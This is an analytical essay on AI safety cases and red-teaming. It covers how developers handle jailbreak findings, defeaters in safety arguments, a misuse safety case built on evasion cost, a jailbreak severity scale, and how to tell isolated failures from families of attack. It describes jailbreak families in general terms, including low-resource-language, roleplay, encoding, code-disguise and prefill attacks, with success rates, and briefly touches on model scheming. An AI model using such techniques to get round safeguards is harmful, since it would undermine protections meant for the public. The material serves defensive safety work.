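# Patching individual red-team failures versus repairing the weakness behind them

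## What a safety case claims and what a patch changes

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write them for machines that can hurt people, such as autonomous vehicles and medical devices, and regulators review them when deciding whether to certify the product (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, *Defeater Cards*, 2026). AI developers have borrowed the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has helped write an example case for misuse safeguards, summarised in its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*. A safeguard is any measure that blocks or limits harmful use, such as training a model to refuse, closing accounts, or running a classifier, which is a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden.

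People who look for failures in a system's safeguards usually find some. The developer then patches the system, checks that the patch works, and continues to describe the system as safe. The patch changes the system, but the safety claim rests on an argument that can still have the same flaw.

### A small safety case

Suppose a company wants to offer a chat assistant to the public and has to show that nobody will get practical help from it with making a chemical weapon. An invented safety case, far smaller than a real one, could run like this:

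- Top claim: members of the public cannot get practical help with chemical weapons from the assistant.
  - Refusal subclaim: the assistant refuses requests for such help, however the user words them. Evidence: a red team made 2,000 attempts over two weeks and got no forbidden answer.
  - Account subclaim: the company closes the accounts of people who keep trying before they get anywhere. Evidence: staff posing as attackers opened 50 accounts, and the company closed all 50 within a day.

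In a safety case, a claim is a statement that needs support, either from evidence or from narrower claims. Inferences connect each claim to its support, but people often leave them unwritten. One inference here is "if 2,000 attempts fail, the assistant refuses however the user words the request". Written out, it looks much weaker than the test result did in the list.

### What a red team can show

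A red team consists of people or programs whose job is to make a system fail before others do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team plays both hostile attackers and ordinary users who cause a failure by accident. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sealed environments in which it trains new ones. A finding is a single failure that the red team has demonstrated and recorded. With chat assistants, the finding is often a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on many different prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one.

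A finding is a counterexample. The refusal subclaim covers every wording, so a single wording that works makes it false, however many others failed. (A claim that the assistant refuses 99.9% of the time is harder to knock over. One success is compatible with it, and a reviewer would need the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in a given test.)

Passing a test supports a safety claim less strongly than failing one counts against it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, argued that if a "tiger team", the term then used for a red team, fails to break in, the system's security is still unknown. That seems too harsh, since a competent team that fails has at least ruled out the attacks it tried. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013), in *Eliminative Induction*, offer a more usable rule. A passed test means nothing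 until someone states which reason for doubt it removes. The 2,000 failed attempts may well remove the concern that blunt requests get through, but they don't address requests in Welsh if nobody tried Welsh.

Zero successes in the 2,000 attempts would put the success rate below about 0.15%, with 95% confidence, only if the attempts were independent random draws from everything attackers will ever try. Red teams do not choose their attempts at random, and neither do attackers, who repeat whatever works.

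Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team may not know how often that prompt would succeed, and has little insight into why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. The developer has to repair something anyway.

### Finding, fix, retest, restored claim

The usual handling of a finding has four steps. With an invented jailbreak, they go as follows:

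1. A red-teamer puts a forbidden request into Welsh, and the assistant answers it. The team records the finding.
2. The developer changes the system.
3. The red team sends the same Welsh request again, and the assistant refuses.
4. The developer marks the refusal subclaim as supported again, and the assistant stays on offer.

The list hides a choice in its second step. The developer could add the Welsh request and some close rewordings to the examples from which the model learns to refuse. That is a point fix, a change aimed at one finding and its close copies. Or the developer could decide that the real trouble lies in safeguards that work properly only in English, and add a classifier that translates every answer into English and checks it before the user sees it. That is a wider repair, a change aimed at the weakness, meaning the property of the system that makes this finding and others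 like it possible. Here is how the two repairs might fare:

| Test after the repair | Point fix | Wider repair |
|---|---|---|
| The original Welsh request | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same request, reworded in Welsh | Mostly blocked | Blocked |
| The same request in Basque | Answered | Blocked |
| A different forbidden request in Welsh | Often answered | Blocked |

Rerunning the original attack covers only the top row, where the two columns agree. To tell the repairs apart, the red team has to try variants, which are changed forms of a known attack that may exploit the same weakness. It can use a held-out test, whose cases were not used to build or tune the repair, or an adaptive retest, in which the attacker knows about the repair and tries to get around it.

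The table may make the wider repair look better than it is, because it assumes that the developer guessed the weakness correctly. The safeguards may work in most languages, with Welsh as an exception. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English after safety training in English alone. They found that refusals carried over surprisingly well, but left open whether the same holds for less widely used languages. Or the weakness may be broader than language, so that any unusual-looking text gets past the safeguards. In that case, the translating classifier would pass every test in the table and still miss jailbreaks that use other kinds of unusual text.

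Naming the weakness is much easier in ordinary software than in an AI model. In one video-processing product, Microsoft's red team traced a finding to an outdated component with a well-known flaw. The product's developers updated the component and moved it into an isolated environment without network access, which should limit the damage from similar undiscovered flaws. The team also tested a model that reads images, which usually refused forbidden requests in typed text but often complied when the instructions appeared inside a picture. The team recorded the weakness as insufficient safety training, which hardly narrows down what to repair.

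Some organisers of red-teaming events now target underlying weaknesses from the start. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* describes a contest at the DEF CON hacker convention whose organisers wanted entrants to look for major flaws in a language model rather than one-off jailbreaks.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. Goodenough and colleagues distinguish these three kinds and illustrate them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

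- A rebutting defeater counts against the claim. Tweety is a penguin. In the chat assistant's case, the assistant has answered a request in Welsh.
- An undermining defeater counts against the evidence. Tweety is actually a bat, so the premise is wrong. For the assistant: the red team tested last month's version of the model, or the program that scored the 2,000 answers misread some of them.
- An undercutting defeater counts against the inference. Tweety does belong to a species that flies, but is still too young. For the assistant: all 2,000 attempts really did fail, and the team wrote every one of them in English.

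The terms vary a little between authors. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing safety cases as diagrams, has only rebuttal and undercutting defeaters, so a doubt about evidence presumably has to go under one of those. Some defeaters also fit more than one type. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a small drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". This could be read as a counterexample to the claim or as a gap in reasoning from measurements taken near the ground. For a repair, the important question is which part of the case has to change.

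Safety-case methods differ in how strictly they treat an open defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, one such method, the top claim has no support until the team has dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The paper also calls for a quick way to investigate vulnerabilities found after release, starting with the most significant. By the Assurance 2.0 standard, a new jailbreak reopens the case at once, and the developer has to update the argument as well as the model.

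### What the patch leaves alone

Goodenough and colleagues work through a case about the keypad of a medical device, where a mistyped setting could harm a patient. The claim is that the design has dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. They list three possible design errors (a user hits two keys at once, users read the markings differently, one press registers twice) and require the case to show that each is under control. Then they write out the rule that connects the list to the claim: if the designers have dealt with all the keypad errors they identified, they have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Writing out the rule makes it obvious that the undercutting defeater is that the designers may not have identified every error.

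If a fourth error turns up and the designers fix it, the list gets longer but the rule gets no stronger. The same is true of the claim "we have fixed every jailbreak anyone has found, so the assistant refuses however the user words the request". The Welsh patch makes the first half of that claim true again, but the second half is, if anything, more doubtful than before, because the earlier search missed the Welsh jailbreak.

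The keypad paper also scores confidence in a claim. If a reviewer has identified *n* reasons to doubt the claim and evidence or argument has eliminated *i* of them, the score is *i*|*n*, read "*i* out of *n*". It is not a fraction, and it has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true. For the narrower claim that the keypad markings are unambiguous, the paper counts six doubts and eliminates four, which gives 4|6. The two remaining doubts are that the people who tried the keypad were not typical and that the conditions in which they used it were not typical.

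Suppose a developer has seven findings and has successfully patched all of them. If only findings count as doubts, the score is 7|7, which means total confidence in this scheme, and the developer can return to a perfect score after every new jailbreak by patching it. Adding the standing doubt that other jailbreaks exist makes the score 7|8, and an eighth finding with its patch makes it 8|9. No number of patches can resolve the standing doubt, because only evidence about failures nobody has seen yet could do that. A case that grows by patches alone risks overfitting, which means doing well on the cases already seen but less well on new ones.

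A patch can even add a doubt to the safety case. One of the undermining defeaters in the keypad case is that the design under review is not the current design. After the Welsh patch, the company's 2,000 attempts are evidence about a system it no longer runs. Most of those results probably carry over, but someone has to argue that they do.

Patching can still be the right response. If the Welsh answer came from one server where an engineer had left a safeguard off, switching it on removes the cause, and the old argument may still hold once someone has checked the other servers. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, lists fixing the system as one legitimate response to evidence against a claim. The developer can also restrict the claim (for example, to say that the assistant is safe for use in English, with other languages blocked) or show that the reported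 error was not an error. If none of these works, the developer can accept the evidence and the lower confidence that follows, typically by adding the new doubt to the argument. Fixing the system is tempting partly because a developer can do it without revisiting the safety case.

### Penetrate and patch

The complaint about patching comes from military computing in the 1970s. Anderson's panel, commissioned by Major Roger Schell of the US Air Force (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*), looked at computers shared by users with different security clearances. It judged that patching known faults was futile for securing such machines without a better technical foundation. Repairs to one large system took more than 250 changes and, with testing, 10 to 15 person-years of work, but a second team then broke in with less than one person-week of effort. Schell (1979),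 in *Computer Security*, wrote of the "penetrate and patch treadmill". He reported that new testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could, and that on Multics, the testers got back in through a flaw created by the manufacturer's corrections.

Both men were arguing for a rival approach, the security kernel, a core of code small enough for designers to analyse completely. People disagree about how well it worked. Schell declared in 2013 that the techniques of the 1980s had produced bug-free software. A fellow panellist replied in Cryptosmith's *The “Bug-Free Software” fallacy* (2013) that the software was merely too hard to patch, and that its owners protected it by controlling everything around it.

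For AI models, Bullwinkel and colleagues think it unrealistic to guarantee safety through technical advances alone. They recommend repeated "break-fix" rounds of red teaming and repair to make attacks more expensive. Anderson's panel had also estimated the cost of attacks, putting it at about $3,000 to break into an existing system, $8,000 once its known flaws were repaired, and at least $100,000 if the maker had rewritten the relevant parts. By these estimates, patches did make attacks more expensive, but that is a much weaker claim than that attacks fail.

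## Tracing a finding to the claim it undermines

The first job after a finding is to work out which part of the safety argument it damages. In the small case, the Welsh jailbreak plainly damages the refusal subclaim. But a developer can also write a case on the assumption that jailbreaks will occasionally succeed. A new jailbreak may then damage the argument badly, slightly or not at all.

### A case built on the cost of evasion

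Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, set out such an argument. This is the example case that AISI helped write. It concerns a hypothetical developer whose assistant would be dangerous without safeguards, and it leaves the kind of harm open. With cyberattacks filled in, the main claims run roughly as follows:

- C0: The assistant does not raise the risk of large-scale harm from cyberattacks above a set threshold.
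  - C1: The only way it could do so is by helping novices along one route, here writing computer viruses.
  - C2: If the safeguards stay in place and the company follows its procedures, help along that route will not push the risk above the threshold.
    - C2.1: The company corrects problems within a month of seeing the risk climb towards the threshold.
    - C2.2: Tests of the safeguards give a cautious upper estimate of the risk for the coming month.
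    - C2.3: That estimate is currently below the threshold.
  - C3: The safeguards stay in place, and keep working, for as long as the assistant is on offer.

C2.2 depends on the most supporting claims. The test requests must resemble what real attackers would ask, and the safeguards in the test must be no stronger than those in use. The red team must be better at evasion than the attackers, who here are novices with little or no expertise and less than $30,000 to spend. The model must behave the same way in tests as it does in use.

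C2.2 depends on how long evasion takes. The tree contains no claim that the assistant always refuses. Each red-teamer works through a set of forbidden requests, and the developer plots the hours spent against the number of requests the assistant has answered. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). A risk model then turns the hours into an estimate of harm, on the reasoning that many novices will give up if evasion takes long enough. The think tank CNAS (2026) similarly expects jailbreaks to persist and thinks good defences make them as difficult as possible.

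Universal jailbreaks matter a great deal to a case like this. Suppose red-teamers normally need ten hours per request, so a hundred answers take 1,000 hours. If a universal jailbreak takes 60 hours to find and three minutes to apply to each request, a hundred answers take 65 hours.

### One jailbreak, four outcomes

A universal jailbreak might disguise forbidden requests as harmless-looking text and get the assistant to help with nearly every request in the test set. Which claim it undermines depends on who found it, how long they took and what the assistant gave them.

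The developer may already have allowed for the jailbreak. If a red-team contractor found it before release after 60 hours of work, the estimate under C2.2 already includes those hours. The developer has also allowed for a jailbreak found after release if finding it took about as long as predicted. The developer still has to patch that jailbreak, because the case counts prompt patching among the safeguards (and provides a separate test of it), but the argument needs only a note that the prediction held. The developer should be able to produce a dated record of the prediction, because otherwise it could claim to have expected any jailbreak.

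A jailbreak can also change a measured number. If somebody posts it on a public forum, a novice can copy it in an hour, and the time needed to get started falls from 60 hours to one. This undermines claim C2.3. The company has to put the new time into its risk model and, if the estimated risk is too high, repair the safeguards or restrict access. The red team then measures again. To catch such changes, the red team in Clymer and colleagues' plan keeps working after release, searches social media and can buy jailbreaks on black markets.

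The measured cost could be very low for some current models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public.

So far, a fix plus new measurements is enough, because nobody has a reason to distrust how the company measures. That changes if the jailbreak undermines an inference. C2.2 relies on the inference that if the red team needs 60 hours, attackers will need at least as long. The evidence that the red team is good enough is about how the company set it up: it hired people with a record of evading safeguards, paid them well for success and gave them at least the access that attackers would have. If an amateur finds the jailbreak in an afternoon after the red team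 has searched for three months without success, that result is evidence that the team is not good enough.

If the company fixes the jailbreak and sends the same red team back, it will get another number it has no reason to believe. It needs a better red team and fresh evidence that the team is better, for instance that it finds flaws staff have planted. Then the company has to repeat the whole evaluation, including the parts unrelated to disguised text.

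One amateur may not prove that much, though, because Clymer and colleagues compare individual red-teamers with individual novices, on average. Thousands of people try to jailbreak an assistant once it is public, and one of them may succeed quickly even if the typical novice has little chance. But the average seems to be the wrong comparison, since every novice can copy the luckiest one. The case addresses copying only through the red team's continuing search of the internet and black markets, which finds a jailbreak after somebody has shared or sold it.

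The jailbreak might also reveal a route to harm that the case never listed. Suppose the jailbroken assistant also finds unknown security flaws in widely used software, which the company's experts had judged it unable to do. C1 is then false. A patch may block this jailbreak, but it doesn't make C1 true, because C1 rests on the experts' reading of capability tests and the model is as capable after the patch as before. The company has to study the new route, write test requests for it, estimate its risk and add a branch to the tree. It may also find that this kind of case cannot cover the new route. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to apply where there are many routes to harm or where a few requests are enough to cause it, and they leave open what to do about harm that comes faster than a developer can respond.

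Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, give an everyday example of a missing branch. An electrician has installed a light and argues that it is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK. A critic objects that all three may work today and fail next week. Showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED answers the objection for the bulb, but not for the switch or the wiring. The real remedy is to rewrite the case so that the top claim states how long the light should last and the argument has one branch for the present and another for the future.

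A real AI safety case has drawn both kinds of objection. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people, each working about one day a week for three months, reviewed a public case from Google DeepMind. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that a model would need to be as stealthy as a top human to cause such harm.

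The reviewers cited two accidents against that step, neither of which involved stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems in 2024, and a faulty code release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The second example is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The reviewers also described routes to severe harm that need no scheming, such as ordinary unreliability, and could not tell whether DeepMind meant to cover harm from mistakes. More tests of Gemini's stealth would not resolve either objection.

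### What happens further up the tree

None of these outcomes shows that C0 is false. If the red team turns out to be weaker than the attackers, the true risk may still be below the threshold, but the company no longer has grounds for saying so.

Bloomfield and colleagues give each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A defeater that holds up, or that nobody has investigated yet, makes the claim it targets unsupported, along with every claim that depends on that one. If a subclaim C1 is false, the claim C0 that depends on it becomes unsupported rather than false. Each step in the argument has the form "if the subclaims are true, the claim is true", so concluding that C0 is false because C1 is false would be a logical fallacy, called denying the antecedent.

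How much it matters that a claim is unsupported depends on what the developer has promised. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if the claim is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", then unsupported amounts to false for anyone outside the company.

A finding can also challenge several claims at once. The amateur's jailbreak casts doubt on the red team and, because it takes little effort, also makes the current estimate out of date. Gohar and colleagues suggest starting with the claim that the finding challenges directly and working outwards. For a case like this one, it probably makes sense to check C1 early, since careful measurements of the virus-writing route don't help much if the assistant can do damage by another route.

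### Severity to attackers and damage to the argument

A developer with several findings has to decide which to deal with first. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it wants developers and governments to use to discuss the risk of each jailbreak in the same terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak had earlier led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model within days of its launch.

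The scale has four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of an expert in the field, or output that greatly speeds up experts.
- Breadth is how many different targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
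- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons to raise it and says there may be others. The jailbreak may have produced one especially dangerous output, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software. It may exploit something so basic to the model that a fix will take a long time. Or it may combine with other open findings into something significantly worse.

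Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour scores zero.

It makes sense to rate broader jailbreaks higher, since universal jailbreaks do the most to make evasion easier. Discoverability and ease of weaponisation also affect how easy evasion is. But a jailbreak with a low rating can still undermine the safety case. If the amateur's jailbreak had only extracted facts that any scanner provides, it would have rated CJS-0, but the red team would still have missed in three months what an amateur found in an afternoon. Conversely, a jailbreak with a high rating may only change a number that the company can measure again after a fix.

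The scale also rates findings one at a time. Suppose three narrow jailbreaks exploit the same weakness over three months, and the company fixes each before the next arrives. Each might rate CJS-1. Anthropic's list of grounds for raising a rating includes combination with other open findings, but that doesn't apply here because the earlier findings are closed. The list doesn't include recurrence after a fix, though it isn't exhaustive, so a grader could still raise the third rating. This limitation is reasonable for a scale that describes individual jailbreaks, but it means the developer has to count recurrences somewhere else.

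*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes ranking which defeaters to investigate first by how much each would reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it would break the logic of the case, how likely it is to hold up and how much work it would take to resolve. A developer could reasonably use the CJS level to decide how urgently to block a jailbreak and this ranking to decide which part of the case to reopen.

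Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks themselves, often by rubrics that outsiders can't see, and have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstand red-teaming. Both have been on the reporting side of such disputes, so their account isn't neutral, but the incentive they describe is real. They support Anthropic's scale and want an independent expert to hear appeals. They also call for published statistics on how severe jailbreaks are and how long developers take to fix them.

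### Keeping the case up to date

Engineers in other fields have tried to make part of this tracing automatic. In a dynamic safety case, the developer keeps revising the case as monitoring data come in. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses the safety performance indicator, an idea from a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim, and a reading on the wrong side of the threshold counts against that claim. For a system that detects traffic cones, the indicator might be the share of nearby cones it misses.

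Herd and colleagues also have to decide how much one bad reading should count. The usual calculation sets belief in a claim at *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), where *r* is the number of observations in favour, *s* is the number against and *W*, usually 2, allows for uncertainty. With 2,000 failed attacks and no successful ones, belief is 2,000/2,002, or 0.9990. One successful jailbreak lowers it only to 2,000/2,003, or 0.9985, even if that jailbreak is universal. They therefore add an immediate penalty for violations, and accept that the result is no longer a textbook Bayesian update.

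In the misuse case, C2.3 is already close to an indicator because it compares an estimate with a threshold. For the claim about the red team, a developer could track the share of working jailbreaks that outsiders find first. It is harder to find an indicator for C1, because a developer can't easily monitor a route to harm that nobody has thought of.

Knowing which claim has failed doesn't show how much more dangerous the system has become. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), from the group that first proposed linking monitoring to changes in the safety argument, makes this criticism of the approach. It notes that part of a safety argument can become invalid without any visible effect on safety.

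Software can limit the rework. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) describes a tool for automated driving that computes which branches of an assurance case a change affects. It first reruns the checks that the change directly affects, and continues to the others only if those results change. This will be harder for frontier AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles including too much incoming evidence, the difficulty of updating arguments automatically and the lack of common standards.

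### What a good log entry contains

A developer can keep a good log without any of this machinery. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method of that name, argues that developers should document their search for defeaters as part of the case, just as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers to find out what such records tend to leave out, and turned the results into a template called a Defeater Card. An entry for the amateur's jailbreak, loosely following their template, might read:

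| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Universal jailbreak, disguised-text family. The assistant answered 9 of 10 test requests. |
| Source | An amateur, through the public reporting form, after about four hours of work |
| Version | The model and classifiers in use on 3 March |
| Claims affected | C2.2 (the red team is better than the attackers) and C2.3 (the estimate is out of date) |
| Reason | The red team searched for three months and missed it. |
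| Assumption | The amateur had no inside knowledge. |
| Severity | High: works on most requests and takes little skill to use |
| Fix and its limits | Classifier retrained on 4 March; no tests yet on other families |
| Remaining risk | The red team may have missed other cheap jailbreaks. |
| Status | Jailbreak blocked. Doubt about the red team open. |
| Look again when | An outsider is first to find another universal jailbreak, or the red team changes. |
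| Related entries | Two earlier jailbreaks that outsiders found first |

The status row has two parts because the jailbreak and the doubt can be resolved at different times. If there were only one box, the company would probably tick it on 4 March. The last row, an addition to the template, lets the developer count recurrences.

One of the cards that Gohar and colleagues filled in themselves shows why the detail is worth having. It concerns a drone that combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The card gives the underlying problem as an unreliable confidence score: when the sensors are badly calibrated, combining them makes their shared errors worse. The remedy on the card is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. That deals with one trigger, glare, and leaves the unreliable score in place. Because the card has separate fields for the reason, the remedy and the remaining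 risk, a reader can spot the mismatch, and the card's status is rightly "open". (The card also gives the affected claim a different number from the one in the accompanying text, so even careful people can lose track of which claim they are challenging.)

Under Assurance 2.0, a developer who has changed the system or the case to deal with a defeater can mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a comment. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding an account of the original problem and how the developer resolved it, because later readers may struggle to follow the entry when the argument it attacked no longer exists in that form.

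A complete log can still mislead. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out or misclassify defeaters to make a case look robust, or fill the log with minor ones while ignoring systemic problems. They suggest outside assessors and automatic collection from failure records as possible remedies. In the log above, the easiest way to cheat would be to delete C2.2 from the row of affected claims. The finding would then look like a change in a measured number, and the 4 March fix and one more round of tests by the same red team would seem to resolve it.

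## Testing whether a failure is isolated or one of a family

Before choosing a repair for the Welsh jailbreak, the developer should find out whether the safeguards fail only in Welsh, in most languages other than English, or on any unusual-looking text. If the jailbreak is dangerous, the developer can block the exact prompt immediately and keep an unpatched copy of the system for these tests.

### When two findings share a weakness

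Two findings share a weakness if a single change, not tailored to either, removes both. Blocklisting both prompts doesn't count, because it is tailored to each. The change also has to leave ordinary use intact. Otherwise, making the assistant refuse everything would count as proof that all findings share one weakness.

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, ran an experiment close to this test. Inside a language model, a prompt becomes long lists of numbers. By comparing the averages for different kinds of prompt, researchers can extract one signal that tracks whether the model represents a request as harmful and another that tracks whether it is about to refuse. Chua and colleagues trained models so that both signals rise together on harmful requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, they compared the result with plain refusal training on the same data:

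| Share of attempts that succeed | Before | Linked signals | Plain refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewriting | 47.0% | 6.0% | 4.7% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Fictional scenes | 24.5% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| Requests disguised as code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 45.5% |
| *Harmless prompts refused, on one test* | 10.9% | 3.5% | 23.9% |

By this test, the first three families share a weakness, and code disguise mostly exploits a different one. Plain refusal training produces the same grouping, so the grouping doesn't depend on the theory about two signals.

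The condition about ordinary use matters. On another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, a rival method brought all four families below 4%, but the model then refused every harmless prompt in two tests of needless refusal. The grouping can also change with the model. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, linking the signals cut code disguise from 68.8% to 24.2%, so code disguise seems to share at least part of its weakness with the other families on that model.

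### How to diagnose a finding

A team can work through a new finding in five steps:

1. Reduce the finding to its necessary parts. Remove each part in turn and see whether the attack still works. If there are only a few parts, test every combination. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, split roleplay prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions, and tried all eight combinations. They found that a part with little effect alone can matter a lot when others are present. The reverse problem also exists: if either of two parts is enough, removing one at a time makes both look unnecessary.
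2. Vary the topic, wording, language, format and length, one at a time. Topic matters because developers protect some topics much more heavily than others. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that his team at AISI took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harms. Run each version several times, since the same prompt can get different answers. Also send a harmless twin with the same topic and form, as Chowdhury and colleagues did for every harmful request. If the assistant refuses the twin too, its refusal may have little to do with harm.
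3. Record which safeguard layer failed. On a test copy, let every layer give its verdict without stopping the request, so that one layer's success doesn't hide another's failure.
4. Try the attack on other models. An attack that works only on close relatives of the model probably exploits something they inherited. One that works on unrelated models suggests a problem with common training methods.
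5. Write down a suspected cause that predicts a failure nobody has seen yet, then test the prediction. The best predictions come out differently under a rival explanation.

Decent evidence supports the fourth step. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests on 20 open models. They measured the similarity of two models by whether both represent the same ordinary prompts as close to each other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer of jailbreaks, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. In *One Leak Away* (2025), a base model's internal states predicted with about 75% accuracy or higher whether a jailbreak would carry over to an unseen fine-tuned version.

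Here is how the procedure might go for the Welsh finding. Suppose the red-teamer had put the request inside a short story, and the assistant has a classifier that checks each request as well as a model trained to refuse. The team makes 20 attempts with each kind of request:

| Forbidden request | Classifier misses it | Model answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh, in a story (the original finding) | 20 | 16 |
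| Welsh, no story | 20 | 15 |
| English, in a story | 1 | 0 |
| Welsh, different topic | 20 | 14 |
| Welsh, four times as long | 20 | 16 |
| French | 20 | 0 |
| Basque (prediction) | 20 | 17 |
| English with odd spelling (prediction) | 2 | 1 |

The story is unnecessary, and the topic and length make little difference, since 16 and 14 out of 20 are practically the same result. The French row is the most informative. The classifier missed all 20 French requests, and only the model's own training stopped them. A team that recorded only the final outcome would see that the assistant refused and mark French as safe.

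The team now suspects that the classifier works only in English and that the refusal training doesn't cover less widely used languages. If so, a Basque request should get past both layers. If the problem were confined to Welsh, the model should refuse the Basque request. The team also sends English text with odd spelling, which should get through if the problem is unusual text. The Basque request gets through and the oddly spelled English mostly doesn't, so both rival explanations look less likely. Another company's model answers the Welsh request 9 times out of 20, which suggests that the problem isn't specific to this company's training.

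The evidence is still limited, because Basque is only one language and zero answers to 20 French requests is consistent with a true answer rate of up to about 14%. The team should try several more languages, chosen in advance. It can also test for a shared weakness without building a finished repair, by translating every request into English on the test copy before either layer sees it. If the Welsh and Basque attacks both stop, and ordinary questions in those languages still get proper answers, the two findings share a weakness.

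To call a finding isolated, the team would need to see nearby variants of the attack fail, and preferably to find a local cause, such as a safeguard left off on one server. If the team has just run out of ideas, the log should say "cause unknown".

### Early explanations of jailbreak families

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations of why jailbreaks work, and later work still uses them. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attack can set these objectives against each other. The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns abilities from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers much less, so it can follow some kinds of request that it never learned to refuse.

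Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, mainly on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, with 32 prompts taken or adapted from the developers' own red teaming. To check the first explanation, they altered the part of an attack that was supposed to create the conflict. An attack that dictated how the answer should begin worked on 22% of the prompts with GPT-4, but on only 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. This is a drop from about seven prompts to two, which is suggestive at best. Another attack's success rate fell from 25% to zero when they reversed its instructions.

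The best evidence for the second explanation comes from a weaker model. One kind of encoded text got GPT-4 to answer 34% of the forbidden prompts but worked on only 3% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly couldn't make sense of the text. An attack may therefore fail to transfer to a second model that has the same weakness but can't read the prompt. Giving that model a harmless request in the same encoding would show whether it can read the text.

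Claude v1.3 was also an early example of a repair aimed at one family of attacks. Anthropic appears to have trained it to refuse harmful roleplay, and it refused every roleplay attack in the test, as well as a harmless control request in the same style. But for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the other attacks worked.

Both explanations are too broad to count as a weakness under the shared-weakness test, since nobody knows of a single change that would remove competing objectives. They are more useful for making predictions. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed a narrower explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, which is that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Without any safety training, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of forbidden requests. That fell to 2.1% when they started its answers with a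 brief apology and refusal, so a model can look safe after learning little more than how to begin an answer with a refusal.

They then made one change to the safety-trained version of the model. They trained it further on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to keep it useful. Three families of attack became less effective:

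- Attacks that supply the first few words of the answer fell from 42.1% to 2.8%.
- Attacks that add an optimised string of text to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%.
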